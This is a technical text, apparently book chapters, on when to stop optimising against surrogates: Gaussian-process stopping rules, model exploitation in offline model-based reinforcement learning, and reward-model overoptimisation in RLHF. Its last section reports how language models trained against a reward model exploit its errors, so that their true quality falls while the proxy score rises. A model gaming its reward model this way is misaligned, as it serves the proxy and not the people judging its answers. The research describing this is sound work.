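The *regret* of a candidate is the true value lost by choosing it instead of the best one. Nobody can calculate it during the search, because the best candidate is unknown, but a Gaussian process can provide an upper limit on it.

Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, used such a limit to decide when to stop tuning the settings of a machine-learning model, such as the number of trees in a random forest. They minimise error, so lower values are better. With mean μ, standard deviation σ and a number β that sets how cautious the limit is, they calculate

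R = min over tested x of [μ(x) + √β σ(x)] − min over all x of [μ(x) − √β σ(x)].

The first term is a pessimistic estimate for the best setting tested so far, and the second is an optimistic estimate for the best setting anywhere. Their difference is the largest improvement still plausible under the model.

They compare R with the noise in the measurements. Ten-fold cross-validation divides the data into ten parts, trains the model ten times with a different part held back each time, and averages the ten errors. If those errors have a variance of s², the variance of the average is roughly (1/10 + 1/9)s², or 0.21s². The search stops when

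R < √(0.21s²).

For example, if the ten errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the threshold is 0.92 points. If the pessimistic estimate is 12.4% and the optimistic one is 11.6%, R is 0.8 points, so the search stops.

The inequality from the chapter on integer programmes motivates this threshold, with the regret in measured error in place of the solver's gap. It doesn't guarantee the result, because it needs an error limit that holds for every setting, while the rule uses the typical noise at the current best setting.

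Makarova and colleagues tested the rule on 19 small data sets. The table compares the rule with stopping after a fixed number of measurements without improvement. It shows the time saved relative to a full run of 200 measurements and, in brackets, the average relative rise in error on separate test data.

| Stopping rule | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement in 10 measurements | 84% (3.1%) | 84% (5.1%) |
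| No improvement in 50 measurements | 50% (1.5%) | 50% (2.1%) |
| Regret below noise | 32% (0.4%) | 14% (0.3%) |

The regret rule saved less time but lost very little accuracy. In another test, on neural networks, the user set the limit on regret directly. With a limit of 0.01, all 200 runs stopped early, but 41 of them (20.5%) had a true regret above the limit. With a limit of 0.0001, 112 runs stopped early, and 12 of those (10.7%) exceeded it.

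### Stopping when a candidate is probably good enough

James Wilson proposed a different rule in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*. The user chooses an acceptable regret ε and an acceptable risk δ. If f* is the best true value anywhere, the search stops when some candidate *x* satisfies

P(f* − f(x) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where P is the probability under the model. To estimate it, the computer draws many complete functions that fit the measurements, finds the maximum of each, and counts how often *x* comes within ε of that maximum. It starts with 64 draws and adds more until the estimate is clearly above or below the threshold. Because a limited number of draws can mislead, Wilson reserves half of δ for that error. With δ at 5%, the search stops only if the estimated probability is at least 97.5%.

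He ran most of the test problems 100 times, with a target success rate of 95%. Some objectives were random functions drawn from a Gaussian process. For these, he could give the surrogate the correct settings, such as the length scale, or have it estimate them from the measurements, as a real user must. The table shows the median number of measurements. The third column shows when the search first measured a good enough candidate, which a real user would not know.

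| Problem | Limit | First good candidate | Rule stopped | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random function, 4 inputs, low noise, known settings | 128 | 27 | 64 | 99% |
| The same, estimated settings | 128 | 35 | 61 | 88% |
| Random function, 4 inputs, high noise, known settings | 256 | 30 | 86 | 96% |
| The same, estimated settings | 256 | 51 | 100 | 92% |
| Branin test function, 2 inputs | 128 | 19 | 33 | 99% |
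| Rosenbrock test function, 4 inputs | 96 | 34 | 84 | 100% |
| Tuning boosted trees, 3 inputs | 128 | 4 | 28 | 99% |

With known settings, the rule met its target on all six kinds of random function. It usually needed far more measurements to confirm a good candidate than to find one, but still stopped well before the limit. A version of Makarova's rule typically ran to the limit on the noisy random functions. That version calculates the pessimistic and optimistic estimates separately, even when both are for the same candidate. The difference between them then stays as wide as the uncertainty about that candidate, although a candidate has no regret relative to itself.

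### When the surrogate's settings are wrong

With estimated settings, the success rate on random functions fell below the target. Some surrogates underestimated how much the function varied, so the search stopped too soon. On Hartmann-6, a test function with six inputs, only 64% of runs succeeded. Most of the failed runs were those mentioned in the first chapter, which settled in a local minimum. Its value was −3.20 and the true minimum was −3.32, so these runs would have counted as successes if ε had been slightly larger than 0.1.

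Wilson also reports that it was easy to construct cases in which a poorly fitted model led to poor stopping decisions. He recommends priors that favour short length scales and large variances, which make the surrogate less confident, and a large fixed budget as a backstop. The budget ends a search that a bad model would prolong, but it does not prevent a bad model from stopping the search too soon.

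In *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, Wang, Wang and Wei (2026) tested both rules on random functions with six inputs and found much worse failures. The target was again 95%, and the table shows the average number of measurements at the lower of two noise levels.

| Stopping rule | Known settings: measurements (success) | Estimated settings: measurements (success) |
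|---|---|---|
| Wilson's | 14 (96%) | 8 (20%) |
| Version of Makarova's | 40 (100%) | 10 (18%) |
| Wang and colleagues' | 483 (100%) | 124 (72%) |
| Full budget | 512 (100%) | 512 (100%) |

Each run began with five measurements, so Wilson's rule stopped after about three more. The surrogate assigned a probability close to 1 that the search had found a good enough candidate, but the search had done so in only one run out of five. Makarova and colleagues did not let their rule stop a search before the 20th measurement, a precaution that would have prevented stops this early.

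Wang and colleagues' rule uses the upper confidence bound. The optimiser picks the candidate with the highest upper bound. If the bounds hold, no candidate's true value exceeds that upper bound, and the picked candidate's true value is at least its own lower bound. Its regret is therefore at most the distance between its two bounds, 2√β σ. A standard proof adds a small term for the points between those it checks. Wang and colleagues reduced the total by about 30% by dividing the permitted risk more efficiently among the steps of the proof.

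Even so, the rule is very cautious. In one example, √β is about 10, so the bounds lie about ten standard deviations from the mean. This explains why the search used almost the whole budget when the settings were known. The rule's success rate averaged 84% over 14 problems, the highest of the rules compared, but reached 95% on only five of them. The proof assumes that the true objective is a random draw from the assumed Gaussian process, so it does not cover a surrogate with the wrong settings.

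### Comparing each measurement with its cost

A user may also care about the cost of each measurement. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping the search when no candidate's expected improvement exceeds the cost of measuring it. In the example with A and B, measuring B is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.4. The user has to express improvement and cost in the same unit. For example, someone willing to spend 1,000 seconds to gain 0.01 in accuracy values a second at 0.00001. The rule comes from a classic problem about opening boxes that have known costs and unknown prizes. Similar reasoning applies to sampling answers from a language model, which a later chapter covers.

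Xie and colleagues measure performance by regret plus the total cost of measurement. They prove that, when their stopping rule is used with either of two matching acquisition functions, the expected total is no worse than stopping after the first measurement. This guarantee is modest and depends on the model being right, but in their experiments many other combinations of acquisition function and stopping rule did worse than stopping immediately.

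Xie and colleagues then tuned neural networks on 35 data sets and compared seven stopping rules. Their rule ranked among the best three on 21 to 28 data sets, depending on the cost level and acquisition function. In a separate count over six data sets, it ended 584 of 600 runs before the limit of 200 measurements. But simple rules, such as stopping after five measurements without improvement, did better on two of three image data sets. Xie and colleagues also did not allow stopping during the first 20 measurements, because the surrogate's settings change a lot early on.

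Expected improvement considers only the next measurement, so a search may stop even though two or three more measurements together would have been worthwhile. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026) examined this problem for searches that can pause and resume the training of each model. In 10 of 21 comparisons, a test planned in advance established that the simple rule was no worse than a more elaborate one, within a set margin. These included seven of the nine comparisons with the highest costs, but none at the lowest cost.

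### More search on a measured score can still do harm

All these rules stop the search because another measurement is not worth the resources it would take, not because further search would do harm. If measurements are exact and the user keeps the best candidate measured, more search cannot make the result worse. It can if the measured score differs from the true objective, as it does when someone tunes a model on validation data. Repeating a measurement on the same validation data mostly repeats its error, so the validation score acts like a fixed surrogate.

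Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often overtuning matters. They define it as the true error of the current best setting minus the lowest true error of any setting that was the best earlier in the search. Suppose the first setting has a true error of 20%, a later one reaches 15%, and the search ends with one at 17%. The overtuning is 2 points, or 0.4 of the 5-point improvement the search had achieved. If this ratio is above 1, the final setting is worse than the first.

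Schneider and colleagues reanalysed runs, mostly of random search or a fixed grid, from seven earlier studies. They estimated true error on separate test data and left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had barely improved it. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and about 10% had a ratio above 1. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs. These results are direct evidence that a longer search can make true results worse, although in most runs it did not.

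Makarova's rule can prevent some of this harm by ending the search earlier, and in some of her team's experiments the stopped runs had lower test error than the full ones. But in the cross-validation experiments, stopping early slightly raised the average test error. The rule uses the size of the noise to judge whether further improvement in the validation score matters, and it has no way to detect that the true error has begun to rise.

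### What carries over to a fixed surrogate

Remaining improvement can also be compared with error when the surrogate cannot be updated, using the solver's gap as the remaining improvement, as in the rule for integer programmes. The error is harder to estimate. Makarova and colleagues can use cross-validation to estimate the noise at the setting they are about to choose, but a designer with a fixed data set usually has no true results near the surrogate's optimum.

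Other stopping signals depend on new measurements. In *Efficient Dynamic and Momentum Aperture Optimization for Lattice Design* (2025), a study of particle accelerators, the predicted score of the chosen designs kept rising, with no clear point at which to stop. The researchers instead compared the current surrogate's predictions with those from 50 rounds earlier, and stopped when the average difference stayed below a threshold chosen from experience. With a fixed data set and a single trained surrogate, the predictions never change, so this difference would be zero from the start.

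Wilson's probability also stays the same if no new measurements arrive, so a designer could calculate it once for every candidate and choose the one most likely to be good enough. If even that candidate's probability is low, the data are too sparse to identify a good design, and searching the same surrogate for longer will not help. A high probability is harder to interpret, because a badly estimated length scale can also produce one, and the designer has no new measurements with which to detect the error.

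## Planning and control with learned simulators

A robot that learns to walk by trial and error needs a lot of practice, and every fall takes time and may break something. *Model-based reinforcement learning* moves most of the practice into a simulator learned from data. At each step the robot is in a *state* (its joint angles and speeds, for example), takes an action and receives a reward, such as the distance it has just covered. The simulator is a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and its *return* is the total reward it earns. The true objective is the policy's return in the real world, and the surrogate is its return in *rollouts*, sequences of simulated steps.

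### How errors build up, and how a policy finds them

The simulator predicts each state from the one it has just predicted, so its errors accumulate. Suppose every prediction adds an error of 0.01, and the system multiplies any existing error by 1.1 at each step, as can happen when a robot is losing its balance. The error is then 0.16 after 10 steps, 0.57 after 20 and 11.6 after 50. If the system multiplied errors by 0.9 instead, the total would never exceed 0.1. The average single-step error is therefore a poor guide to the error at the end of a long rollout. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) found that one simulator's predicted states began to grow out of control after about ten steps. Normalising the signals inside the network kept the predicted states within bounds.

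Training a policy in the simulator adds a further problem because it favours actions whose returns the simulator overestimates. If no robot in the data ever leaned far forward, the simulator may wrongly predict that a leaning robot runs fast and stays upright. Training then rewards leaning and moves the policy towards states where the simulator has the least data. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect on a simulated swimming robot. With a single network as the simulator, the predicted return rose by the end of each round of policy training while the real return fell. Lombardi and Milano had warned that more search on a surrogate could make the true result worse.

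The same thing can happen with a fixed data set. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies in a learned simulator without any protection against its errors. The policies often matched those from the best methods that use no simulator, but on several robots, real performance dropped quickly after a few hundred updates. Someone who knew when to stop training could have kept the policy from before the drop.

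### Stopping when the models no longer agree

Kurutach and colleagues built a rule for this. Their method works in rounds:

1. Run the current policy on the real system for 3,000 steps and add the results to the data.
2. Train an ensemble of networks on all the data so far. They differ only in their random starts and in the order in which they receive the data.
3. Improve the policy in rollouts, with a randomly chosen network predicting each step.
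4. Stop when too few of the networks predict that the policy is still improving, and return to step 1.

For the last step, they run the new policy and an older version in each of the *K* networks and continue only while

(1/K) × (number of networks in which the new policy has the higher return) > 0.7.

With five networks, at least four must predict an improvement. The check runs after every five updates, and training stops once the policy has failed it for 25 updates. The "trust region" in the paper's title is separate from this check. It limits how much one update can change the policy, but does not keep the policy close to the data.

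Lombardi and Milano, writing in the same year, did not know of any rule of this kind, perhaps because this one came from robot control rather than combinatorial optimisation.

The tests used six simulated robots, from the swimmer to a humanoid. The method matched leading methods that don't use a learned simulator, while using about a hundredth as much real data. Results improved as the ensemble grew from one network to 5, 10 and 20. The improvement was clearest on the half-cheetah (a two-legged runner) and the four-legged ant, whose movements are harder to predict.

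Kurutach and colleagues replaced the stopping rule with several alternatives and kept everything else the same, using five networks. Stopping after a fixed number of updates worked well if the number was right, but that number had to be tuned. The ensemble rule worked well on all the robots they compared, and they did not have to change its settings, such as the 70% threshold, for each robot.

One alternative stopped training according to the policy's real performance, which a user would not normally know. It did worse than the ensemble, although it should have been the ideal rule. Kurutach and colleagues explain that it was too cautious, so the robot explored too little and the simulator stayed poor. In their method, a policy that exploits an error then collects real data about it, much as Bayesian optimisation measures candidates that the surrogate may overrate. Some exploitation is therefore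 useful, but this benefit disappears with a fixed data set, so the experiment does not show how well the rule would work there.

They also varied how the ensemble generates rollouts. On the half-cheetah, using the average or the median of the networks' predictions did not prevent exploitation, and performance fell late in training. Picking one of the networks at random at each step was the most reliable method, because a policy could not exploit the errors of any one network.

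The rule counts how many networks predict an improvement but ignores the size of the predicted change, so training continues if four networks predict a tiny gain and the fifth predicts that the robot will fall over. It also fails to stop training when a policy exploits an error that the networks share, because they will all predict an improvement.

### Ending a rollout where the simulator is unreliable

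Kidambi and colleagues designed MOReL for *offline* reinforcement learning, where the data are fixed and nobody can try out a policy before the final choice. They change the simulator so that a policy gains nothing by entering states where its predictions may be wrong. They add an artificial state called HALT, which a rollout can never leave. In the altered simulator:

- if the action *a* in state *s* counts as unknown, the next state is HALT
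- otherwise, the next state is the one that the learned simulator predicts
- the reward is −κ for every step in HALT, and the normal reward r(s, a) elsewhere.

To decide what counts as unknown, they use four networks and calculate the largest distance between any two of their predictions,

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖.

The pair is unknown if this exceeds a threshold, which the user has to tune.

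For example, suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, κ is 1, and a reward *t* steps ahead counts 0.99ᵗ as much as one now. A policy that earns 1 in each of ten steps and then enters HALT gets about 9.6 from those steps and −90.4 from HALT, for a return of about −81. A policy that stays in known states and earns nothing has a higher return, 0.

HALT ends a simulated rollout, not the search for a policy. Kurutach's rule lets rollouts run their usual length but stops the policy training. Lombardi and Milano also proposed stopping the search. MOReL instead corrects the surrogate and then searches it thoroughly. Its real return kept rising almost steadily even after many updates, so there was no decline for a stopping rule to prevent.

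Giving unknown states a low reward matters as much as ending the rollout there. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that cutting a rollout short and counting zero reward afterwards is equivalent to sending it to a HALT state with a reward of zero. This discourages a policy only if it could have earned more than zero by continuing. If normal rewards are negative, as when each step is penalised for the energy it uses, a policy could improve its score by entering unknown states.

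Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's real return cannot fall far below its return in the altered simulator. Let *R* be the largest possible reward and γ the discount (0.99 in the example). If κ equals *R* and the starting states are known, then

real return ≥ altered return − 2γRα/(1 − γ)².

Here α is the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for any known state and action. The denominator is squared because errors build up over a rollout, so a useful guarantee requires a very small α. With *R* at 1 and γ at 0.99, returns range from −100 to 100. An α of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 198, which makes the guarantee almost meaningless, while an α of 0.0001 allows about 2. The proof also requires certainty that the error in known states is at most α, which disagreement between four networks cannot provide. In the experiments, however, the altered return never exceeded the real one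 by much.

### Subtracting a penalty

*MOPO* takes a softer approach. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, leave the rollout running and reduce the reward at each step to

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u(s, a) is the estimated error of the simulator. A policy can then take a few risky actions and return to familiar states, provided that the gain is worth the penalty.

The proof that this is safe compares runs that follow the simulator for the first *j* steps and reality afterwards. Moving the switch one step later changes the expected return only through the simulator's error at that step. Adding up the changes for every *j* gives the whole difference between the simulated and the real return. If the penalty at each step is at least as large as the change that an error there could cause, the penalised return cannot exceed the real one:

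real return ≥ penalised return.

It also follows that the real return of the policy with the best penalised return is at least that of any other policy, minus twice the other policy's total penalty. The policy that collected the data should have a small total penalty, because the simulator learned from the states that policy visits. The final policy should therefore be about as good as the data-collecting policy, or better.

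All this depends on *u* being at least as large as the true error for every state and action, which Yu and colleagues cannot ensure. They estimate *u* as the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they tune λ by hand to compensate.

Yu and colleagues compared this estimate with other penalties on four tasks. The first two use fixed data from robots at various stages of training. In the other two, the data come from robots that learned to run straight ahead, but the new policy has to make the half-cheetah jump or the ant run at an angle of 30 degrees. The table shows average real returns. They could not calculate the true error for two of the tasks.

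| Task | No penalty | Predicted standard deviation | Ensemble disagreement | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, running | 6,409 | 6,406 | 6,449 | 6,984 |
| Walker, walking | 1,421 | 1,916 | 1,924 | – |
| Half-cheetah, jumping | −981 | 4,017 | 3,577 | 3,819 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 19 | 2,531 | 2,256 | – |

On the ant task, the runs in the data would have earned an average of 867 and a maximum of 2,312. A policy trained in the simulator without a penalty did far worse than the average run, while one trained with MOPO's penalty beat the best run. On the jumping task, results without a penalty varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 5,625. The penalty made no difference on the familiar running task, although penalising the simulator's true error would have helped.

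The penalty did not help everywhere. MOPO scored higher than a similar method without a penalty on 11 of 12 standard offline tasks. The exception was a one-legged hopping robot with data from good policies, where MOPO scored 23.7, the other method 56.0, and simply imitating the data 111.9, with 100 being expert performance. MOPO also failed when the ant had to turn by 60 or 90 degrees, for which the data contained hardly any useful movements. A penalty can keep a policy away from the simulator's errors, but it can't supply knowledge that is missing from the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the penalty for use with real robots.

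### Does disagreement track the simulator's errors?

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained simulators on one data set and measured the errors on data that other policies had collected with the same robot. To repeat the test on the states an optimiser reaches, they trained policies in the simulator without a penalty, kept the five whose returns the simulator overestimated most, and replayed every simulated step in the real environment (itself a physics program) to find the error.

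The table shows the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and true error. It is 1 if ranking the predictions by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Estimate | Half-cheetah: other data | Half-cheetah: exploited | Hopper: other data | Hopper: exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO's | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MOReL's | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
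| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The uncertainty estimates are informative even about exploited states. But on the half-cheetah they became clearly less reliable there, which is where a penalty or threshold has to work. The failure predictors for wings similarly lost accuracy on the optimisers' own designs. Rank correlation also measures only how well the estimates order the errors. MOPO's guarantee needs an estimate that is never too small, which even a perfect rank correlation would not ensure.

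Lu and colleagues also found that the uncertainty estimates follow the simulator's error more closely than they follow distance from the data. An ensemble's uncertainty can be low for states far from the data, and sometimes the simulator is accurate there. A trust region based on distance alone would exclude those states.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cites COMBO, a later offline method, as evidence that unreliable uncertainty estimates can damage performance. COMBO uses conservative estimates of future reward instead of uncertainty estimates. Lu and colleagues caution that COMBO's better results might have come from implementation details. The survey also distinguishes a wrong uncertainty estimate from a correct one that the planner ignores, since the two failures look alike from outside.

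### Limiting the uncertainty of a whole rollout

MOReL checks each step by itself, so a long rollout can pass every check and still drift far from reality. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add a limit on the total. At every step, their method, Infoprop, calculates how much uncertainty about the real next state would remain for someone who had seen the simulated one. This *information loss* is zero if the simulator is perfect. The rollout ends when

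- the loss at one step exceeds a limit λ₁, or
- the sum of the losses so far exceeds a limit λ₂.

If the per-step limit λ₁ is 1 bit and the total limit λ₂ is 5 bits, a rollout that loses 0.2 bits per step never exceeds λ₁ but ends after 25 steps because it reaches λ₂. Frauenknecht and colleagues calculate the loss for every step in the real data, then set λ₁ to the 99th percentile and λ₂ to 100 times the 1st percentile. A rollout can therefore last about 100 steps if all its predictions are as precise as the best 1%.

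Infoprop also changes how the simulator moves from one state to the next. Kurutach's team chose a random network from the ensemble at each step, which adds the networks' disagreement to the simulated movement as if it were natural variation. Infoprop estimates how much variation comes from this disagreement and removes it. Kurutach's team wanted the extra variation because it made the policy robust, while Frauenknecht's team wanted simulated data that resembled real data.

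Infoprop produced useful rollouts of up to 100 steps on the hopper, compared with about ten for two earlier methods. Its policies matched or beat those of the stronger earlier method on several robots. Learning was unstable on the humanoid, however, even though the simulated data were excellent. Frauenknecht and colleagues think the likely cause is overfitting in the network that estimates future rewards. Infoprop assumes that the networks' average prediction has no bias in the region where a rollout may continue. An error shared by all the networks adds nothing to the information loss, so it would not end the rollout.

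*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar idea while the simulator is still learning. It records the model's typical uncertainty a chosen number of steps ahead, then cuts later training rollouts when their uncertainty reaches that level. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to make a finished policy more robust by planning against disturbed predictions. In one experiment, the new policy was better than the original only if the method ended rollouts where the ensemble disagreed, and was worse otherwise.

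### When caution costs performance

Kidambi and colleagues accept that MOReL will treat a state as unknown when the networks disagree about it, even if their average prediction is nearly right. Part of their proof shows that if the best real policy first enters an unknown state after *T* steps, avoiding such states lowers the return by at most 2Rγᵀ/(1 − γ). With the same numbers as before, this limit is 181 if *T* is 10 and 1.3 if *T* is 500. The loss can therefore be large mainly when good behaviour requires unfamiliar actions early on.

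Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines. All the data come from machine A, which pays out half the time, so the ensemble is about ten times as uncertain about machine B. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, a policy always plays A, however good B is. Ni and colleagues instead train a policy without a penalty to do well on average over all the networks in the ensemble. That policy tries B for a while and then keeps to the better machine. If it spends ten of 100 plays testing B, and B pays out 90% of the time, the policy wins about 90 times, compared with about 50 for always playing A. If B pays out 10% of the time, the policy wins about 46 times.

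This advantage depends on real feedback after training, since the policy has to observe B's results before it can commit. A designer who makes one final choice gets no such feedback. A bad try also does little harm in this example, which is not true for a robot that might fall.

Ni and colleagues then added penalties of different sizes to their full method. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert, and the last two rows leave out tasks where the method scored zero.

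| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running (NeoRL) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Heavy penalties made results worse on average, and significantly worse on six of eight low-quality data sets. But a penalty roughly doubled the score on two hopper tasks, one of which used data from a random policy. MOReL had also scored 53.6 on random hopper data, where no other method in its comparison exceeded 13. So low-quality data alone does not show that caution will lower scores. Across each full benchmark, the best cautious method still had a higher average than Ni's method.

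Ni and colleagues use no penalty, but they end a rollout when uncertainty exceeds the highest value found anywhere in the real data. This limit often allows hundreds of steps. When they lowered it to the 99th percentile, the average score on the first group of tasks fell from 80.1 to 45.1, and at the 90th percentile it fell to 22.5.

This is because MOReL assigns a low reward to the rest of the run after the cut, while Ni's method uses a learned estimate of future reward, which tends to be too high. With a discount of 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. Ending rollouts early therefore made Ni's method rely more on its least reliable part. A shorter rollout is cautious only if the value assigned to the rest of the run is also cautious.

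Ni and colleagues chose two other settings for each data set by testing policies in the real environment, which is common in this field. They kept those settings when they varied the penalty and the limit, which favours the version they had tuned. A user with only a fixed data set could not choose the settings this way.

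## Training language models against a reward model

Developers also use reinforcement learning to turn a language model that can continue a text into one that gives helpful answers. Here the policy is the language model, and the true objective is how good people find its answers. Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers collect a limited number and train a network, the *reward model*, to predict the rest. It can score any answer, and its score is the surrogate. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

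### From comparisons to a score

People usually compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, set out the standard way to learn from such choices. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that people prefer A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

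Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change the predicted chances.

Reinforcement learning then raises the score. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the language model in small steps that make high-scoring answers more probable. It is common to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the reward for an answer *y* becomes

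r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the tuned model and the starting model give to *y*. An answer that the tuned model gives 100 times as often as the starting model loses 4.6β. Averaged over the tuned model's answers, the penalty is β times the KL divergence.

### The gold score rises, then falls

Measuring how optimising against a reward model affects real quality would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each small reward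 model, using reinforcement learning and, separately, *best-of-N*, which leaves the language model unchanged, samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the surrogate's score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-N: d(a − bd)
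- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and between reward models. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for N up to 1,000. It then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence follows from N alone. Take an answer that outscores a share *u* of the answers the model might give. It wins if the other N − 1 answers all score lower, which has a probability of uᴺ⁻¹. Best-of-N therefore returns it N × uᴺ⁻¹ times as often as a single draw would. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winning answers gives

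KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

provided that ties are negligible. The table uses invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| N | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The peak is at d = a/(2b), which is 2 here, and its height is a²/(4b). The curve is flat near the top, so any N from 40 to 600 comes within 4% of the best result. For reinforcement learning, the peak is where log d = a/b − 1, and the gain falls to zero at 2.7 times that distance.

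Results on single prompts are much less regular than the averages. Gao and colleagues print the answers that a small reward model scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, and had a much higher surrogate score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score was higher than the sponge's.

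Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because normally distributed errors that are independent of the true value would reduce the gain but could not make the score fall (see the chapter on the optimiser's curse). For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher and continues to do so well past the point where extra length helps.

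### Why the peak is invisible without the gold score

The surrogate's score rises roughly in proportion to *d* both before and after the gold score peaks, so it doesn't show where the peak is. Small differences in the constants also shift the peak a lot. If *b* were 0.2 instead of 0.25, the best N would be about 1,400 instead of 147. Gao and colleagues could estimate *a* and *b* only because they had gold scores to fit.

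Some regularities might help predict the peak in a new case from a known one. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well. But finding the first peak would still require true judgements, and a KL value found for best-of-N would not apply to reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL for the same gain.

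Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000, and tested best-of-N with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The gain at the peak grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest reward model, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57% for M itself. These results rule out growth in proportion to M but barely separate the other two. The advantage of the square root was clearer for the larger reward models. √(log M) rises by only 40% between the smallest data set and the largest.

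They also prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed gold scores, the average gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once the KL divergence passes the second term, the data limit the gain. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL of about log(pM). Taken literally, this sets N at about 2.7pM. With 300,000 comparisons, N would be about 800 if *p* is 0.001 and 8,000 if it is 0.01. They describe *p* as a stylised quantity, and in the experiments they located each peak with the gold score. The theory also doesn't predict a fall. The surrogate in their proof is the posterior mean of the gold score, and more search on a correct posterior mean does no harm on average.

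Some newer methods, which tune the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. A correction for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

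### Limiting the KL divergence

A developer who can't tell when the gold score peaks can still limit how far the language model moves from its starting point, in the hope that the reward model's errors stay small nearby. Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the model had reached. A stronger penalty made the model settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect as stopping the training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

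Replacing the reward model during training could help more. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a total distance d into *k* rounds, with a reward model retrained on fresh judgements before each, would add b × d × log k to the gold score. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round peaks at 1.4, and covering the same distance in four rounds would add 1.9. They assumed, but did not test, that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up.

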